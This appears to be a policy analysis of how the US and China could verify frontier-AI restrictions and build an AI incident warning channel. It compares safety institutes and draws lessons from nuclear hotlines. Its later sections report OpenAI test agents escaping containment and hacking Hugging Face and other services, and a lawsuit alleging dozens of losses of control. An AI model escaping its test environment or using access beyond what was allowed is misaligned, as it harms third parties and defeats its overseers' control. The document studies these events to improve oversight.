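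Small clusters matter because researchers can develop new ideas with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Testing whether an idea works at full scale requires far more. Inspectors might therefore catch a large secret training run but miss the research that would make the next one cheaper and easier to hide.

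Other proposals would check a known data centre without revealing the model inside it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a developer records digital fingerprints of the model during training. A checker later loads part of the model into protected hardware, confirms that it matches the fingerprints, and repeats some of the training steps. The hardware outputs only a pass or a fail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips to act as a trusted third party between governments.

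Both methods need hardware that the two countries trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Washington would probably be just as wary of a Chinese device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides must trust. The recording is only raw evidence, so someone would still have to establish whether the cluster's work broke the rules.

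*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that would let a customer detect whether a company had replaced the promised model with one that behaves very differently. A government might use something similar to check that a developer had released the version it tested. But the method assumes the model was trained correctly, and it cannot show that the approved model is safe.

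Scher also suggests having an AI system read a developer's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to be sure that the developer had handed over all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. If it reported a possible violation, the developer might call the report a mistake and refuse to reveal the code that would settle the matter.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats verification as partly a problem of institutional design. Someone has to decide how to respond to a failed check while there is still time to act. A right to inspect may be of little use if governments are reluctant to exercise it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Ending a restriction could also cause disputes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026)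 warns that even when an agreement clearly defines the conditions for relaxing its limits, it may be hard to produce evidence that every signatory trusts.

Chinese and Western researchers are already studying these problems together. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song, Siddiqui, Ding and colleagues argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two countries cooperate. Neither government has announced a trial of such methods with the other. The two governments could start with a model that is already public and have each country's engineers try to cheat the other's checks. Both would learn which methods fail without having to expose a secret model.

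## What institutions governments need before they can talk usefully

Someone in each government would need the authority to send engineers and tell them what they could say before American and Chinese engineers could try to cheat each other's checks. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the main governments had got with the five prerequisites by early December 2026.

| Prerequisite | United States | China | EU | UK |
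|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political mandate | Yes, for a narrow dialogue | Yes, from Xi | Clear for enforcing its own law, less so for talks with Beijing | Clear for testing models and hosting others |
| Responsible office | Treasury leads the talks; no public contact for alerts | A vice premier leads the talks; no public contact for alerts | AI Office for companies' reports, member states for defence | Science ministry for testing, Foreign Office for diplomacy |
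| Technical expertise | Strong but thinly staffed | Growing, and spread across many institutes | Growing, with a small enforcement unit | Strong |
| Definitions | Some states share one; no general federal one | An official risk framework | A legal definition of a serious incident | None in AI law |
| Rules on disclosure | No public rules on what to tell China | No public rules, and broad secrecy laws | Sharing allowed under confidentiality agreements | No public rules for AI incidents |

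Washington and Beijing are strongest on the mandate and weakest on the practical matters needed to carry it out. The EU has definitions and legal powers but no seat in the US-China dialogue.

Asia Society describes the main weakness in both capitals as an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test frontier models are not the people with power. In Washington, several agencies also want to lead on frontier models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber defence from the White House, has pushed for the role. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and more AI expertise, but as a spy agency it is an awkward choice for the first meetings with China.

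China has a text that American officials could use as a starting point for agreeing on definitions. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee and national computer emergency team updated their AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control as well as cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. American officials could propose changes to this framework instead of bringing their own list. That approach would also suit Beijing's wish for equal treatment.

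Disclosure may be getting harder. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries promise to allow normal international exchanges, but a Chinese engineer would still want to know whether describing a way to contain an agent requires a licence.

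### Four bodies with different powers

| Body | Mandate | Staff or budget | Access to models | Authority to speak for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests and measures advanced AI, within the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can advise a delegation but not commit the government |
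| UK AI Security Institute | Researches and tests serious AI risks, within the science ministry | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can advise ministers but not commit them |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it | Can speak for the Commission on the Act, but not for member states on defence |
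| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links Chinese research institutes and presents their work abroad | Not public | None of its own | None that is public |

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it can compare models from rival companies. Its political position is much weaker than its technical one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the June executive order. A Chinese counterpart could reasonably doubt that CAISI would have the same leader at the next meeting.

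CAISI also tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but the American body best able to discuss testing with China also publishes material that helps American companies compete.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration in October to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Mandatory testing would give American delegates information that doesn't depend on each company's goodwill.

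The British institute is larger and has been more stable in recent years, although the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. Companies take its results seriously. In its account of the July attack, OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that such models can sustain long cyber operations. But the institute can't force a company to hand over a model, and Britain would still need ministers or diplomats to negotiate.

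The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people. That is a small team to assess models from every leading developer, let alone advise diplomats.

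CnAISDA looks like China's equivalent of these bodies but is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies close to the industry ministry. Its founders unveiled it around the Paris summit in February 2025, when foreigners were looking for a Chinese equivalent. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. If CAISI sent it a test result and asked for a second opinion, CnAISDA would have to pass the request to a member, and it's unclear who would be responsible for the answer.

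The members are not straightforward substitutes. Washington put the Beijing Academy on its trade blacklist in 2025, which would make technical exchanges with it legally and politically awkward. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work inside developers as closely as CAISI's do. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has power over developers because it runs the registration system for AI services, but it specialises in content and data.

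China could still assemble a good delegation from these parts. It might include a tester from Shanghai AI Lab, someone from the national computer emergency team to deal with incidents, and a regulator who can give instructions to companies. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who heads a government-linked AI safety institute in Beijing and has worked with the UN. His presence would suggest that China wanted a technical discussion.

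### The network of institutes

Ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

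The network's most practical work has been joint testing:

- In November 2024 American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1, covering general knowledge, languages and invented answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- In early 2025 members tested two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders still needed human checks.
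- In July 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities. They learned that testers need to read the record of what an agent did as well as check whether it finished the task.

These results are modest, but they matter for diplomacy. If close allies can get different scores from the same model because of a setting, so can an American and a Chinese team, and each might suspect the other of cheating. The network's members have learned to check each other's settings before comparing scores.

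China has never been a member of the network. It had no official institute to send when the network began, and the founders were mostly American allies and partners. Membership would still raise problems now. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and people in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology. The network's joint tests partly avoid this problem because several used models that anyone can download. Singapore, which belongs to the network and hosts Chinese scientists, could invite a Chinese institute to repeat one of the tests without offering it membership.

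### What earlier crisis lines needed

Unlike a comparison of test scores, an incident warning can't wait for a convenient date. The usual model for a warning line is the one between Washington and Moscow. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces it to an American working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Two months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters.

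The hotline that opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963 used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a hasty translation. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators worked day and night and sent test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The agreement made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its own leader.

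The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the flight for an American intervention. A government sending a warning about AI would likewise be explaining something the other side might see but misunderstand.

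The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until 1971 which nuclear accidents required a message. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or "any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" is useful because under it a government must send a warning before it knows the cause.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres handled routine messages, such as notices of missile launches and inspections, while the hotline remained available to leaders. They had permanent staff and standard forms, and the two sides met at least once a year. Because the staff exchanged so many ordinary messages, they knew the system worked before anyone needed it urgently.

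In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to also use the centres for questions about serious cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, though people still argue about whether it had any effect.

Hotlines have worked less well between the United States and China. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not answer calls from American officials, even though the presidents had had a hotline since 1998. The defence ministries got their own line in 2008, but the Chinese defence minister declined an American call after the balloon incident of 2023. China said the United States had not created the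 right atmosphere for a conversation.

In both cases, Chinese officials needed political approval before they could speak, and in 2023 their government also used silence as a protest, so better equipment would not have helped. An AI channel would need officials on both sides with standing permission to acknowledge a message, even when they had no permission to discuss it.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

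In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its models when agents built on them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The incident is a case for considering how an AI channel would have worked, had one existed.

Neither government could have been the first to know. Hugging Face's security team found the intruder and stopped it, but did not at first know whose agent it was. OpenAI's team noticed unusual activity on its own side, and OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until 21 July, when OpenAI said the agent was its own.

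If the victim had been the Shanghai hospital in the earlier example, Chinese officials could have spent those five days unsure who was responsible. OpenAI could have told them, but the Chinese government had no obvious way to ask it.

Warning signs may have appeared earlier. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, that the White House was following the case, but that doesn't show when officials first heard about it.

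No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident at Hugging Face. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the state laws set high thresholds for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

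The date of discovery is not public, so the table assumes it was 13 July, the last day of the attack, to show what each deadline would have meant.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest date | Application to this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 28 July | State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold |
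| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 16 July | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | 18 July | Depends on whether the attack caused a "serious incident" |

Even if California's law had applied, OpenAI could have waited until a week after its public announcement to report. The report would then have gone to the state's emergency office, and there was no published procedure for passing it to the Treasury. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws also limit what officials may share from companies' assessments of models they use internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

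The European Commission seems to have heard earlier. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI also filed an EU report on a separate case in which its agents took over a German wiki. That incident took place in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

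If OpenAI had called CAISI as soon as it recognised its own agents, CAISI could have assessed the danger but could not have contacted Beijing on its own authority. The White House would probably have consulted the NSA, which might have objected to revealing what the model could do, and the Treasury, which runs the talks with China. If these four offices had each taken six hours, one after another, Beijing would have heard a day later. The warning would still have been useful, because the attack lasted about four days.

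Companies and hospitals would have needed the warning too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) usually works with operators of critical infrastructure, but the White House left it out of a new AI task force this autumn. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that leaving CISA out could make it harder for the task force to work with those operators.

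The first message would have had to be short, because the reported facts kept changing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected its account of the attack's length and, on 30 July, of who had been responsible for one part of the activity. OpenAI reported on 28 July that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, so a message on 13 July saying that only Hugging Face was affected would have been wrong.

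Washington could have said that an American company's test agents had left their test environment and entered the systems of a company that hosts AI models, that no government had ordered this, and that it did not yet know whether the agents had reached China. It could have added the internet addresses they were using, a technical contact and a time for the next update. It would not have needed to name the unreleased model or explain how the agents got out.

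China's computer emergency team could then have searched Chinese networks for those addresses. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, so they could have checked their accounts and files for changes. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, which would have helped. Beijing could then have replied that it had found nothing, or sent evidence that OpenAI lacked.

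This case may not have deserved a warning to Beijing, since no Chinese victim is publicly known. The intrusion into Australia's health statistics database a month earlier is a clearer case for a warning. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed records tied to individuals. A similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry could easily look like espionage, but it would probably fall outside California's definition because nobody would have been hurt.

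### What the incident channel still lacks in public

The two governments have not published a threshold for using the channel. If it is too low, officials will receive more warnings than they can handle. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If five American developers each had 80 such cases a year and the US government reported all of them, China would receive more than one warning a day. If the threshold required deaths or a billion dollars in damage, as parts of California's law do, none of the cases described here would have qualified.

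A workable rule might be to send a warning when an agent is outside its developer's control and the developer can't rule out that it has reached systems in the other country. The Australian intrusion would have qualified if it had happened in China, but an agent that broke a rule inside a company's own network would not qualify.

Neither government has named the office that would handle its end of the line. A permanent duty desk could receive a message at any hour and pass it to technical staff. Each side would also need deputies, since a line that depends on one official stops working when that official can't be reached.

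There is no public format for US-China incident messages either. The European Commission has published a template for companies' reports of serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing. The US-China form could include a similar statement. It should also separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects, because early accounts will often be wrong.

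Rules on confidentiality are harder to write. Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers have found that China's intelligence service can access these reports. The NSA also keeps some flaws secret so that it can use them. Each side will therefore hesitate to describe a flaw before the product's owner has fixed it. They could agree to share signs of an attack immediately, withhold details of the flaw until it is fixed, and use what they receive only for defence. Neither could fully check the last promise, so the first message should contain nothing that would be disastrous if the recipient misused it.

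Each government's duty desk should confirm receipt of a message within an hour, whatever the state of relations, and say when a fuller answer will come. Confirming receipt would not commit either government to accept the other's explanation. The two governments could exchange regular test messages to check whether both desks follow this rule before a real incident occurs.

### Whether the institutions have to come first

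Some people think governments should start working together before these institutions are in place. Kyle Chan wants them to begin with selective sharing and "build this as we go along", China Daily reported. On this view, officials learn which offices and rules they need by trying to work together, and a government that waits for a perfect structure will never start.

The Cold War record gives a good deal of support to the view that governments can open a channel before they agree on the rules and institutions around it. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline eight years before they agreed which nuclear accidents required a message, and 24 years before they agreed to set up the risk reduction centres. If they had insisted on settling those matters first, they would not have had the hotline in 1967, when it was useful.

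International meetings have also led governments to create AI institutions. An agency that soon has to send someone to a meeting has a reason to decide who is in charge. Britain announced its safety institute just before it hosted the Bletchley summit, and China's CnAISDA appeared around the time of the Paris summit. Asia Society, which emphasizes bureaucratic weakness more than most, thinks the US-China talks could push China to concentrate its model testing in a smaller, more powerful group of institutes.

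The American-Chinese telephone lines, however, are evidence that opening a channel does not always create a working institution. Senior officials had agreed to them, but the lines failed when one side did not answer. The 2024 Geneva dialogue also produced no lasting process after its first meeting. Contact can create institutions if the people involved keep meeting and have problems to solve.

Scenario exercises would be a good way to combine the two approaches. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, along with talks on terminology. If the two governments worked through the Hugging Face case, they might find that the Americans would have called the Chinese commerce ministry while the Chinese waited for a call to their computer emergency team. A few such exercises could produce thresholds and message formats.

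Governments can't wait for the talks to produce two of the institutions they need. The channel needs a staffed desk at each end from its first day, so that someone is there to receive a warning. American officials also need a reliable way to hear from American companies within hours. Congress or the administration would have to create that, because Chinese negotiators can't provide it.
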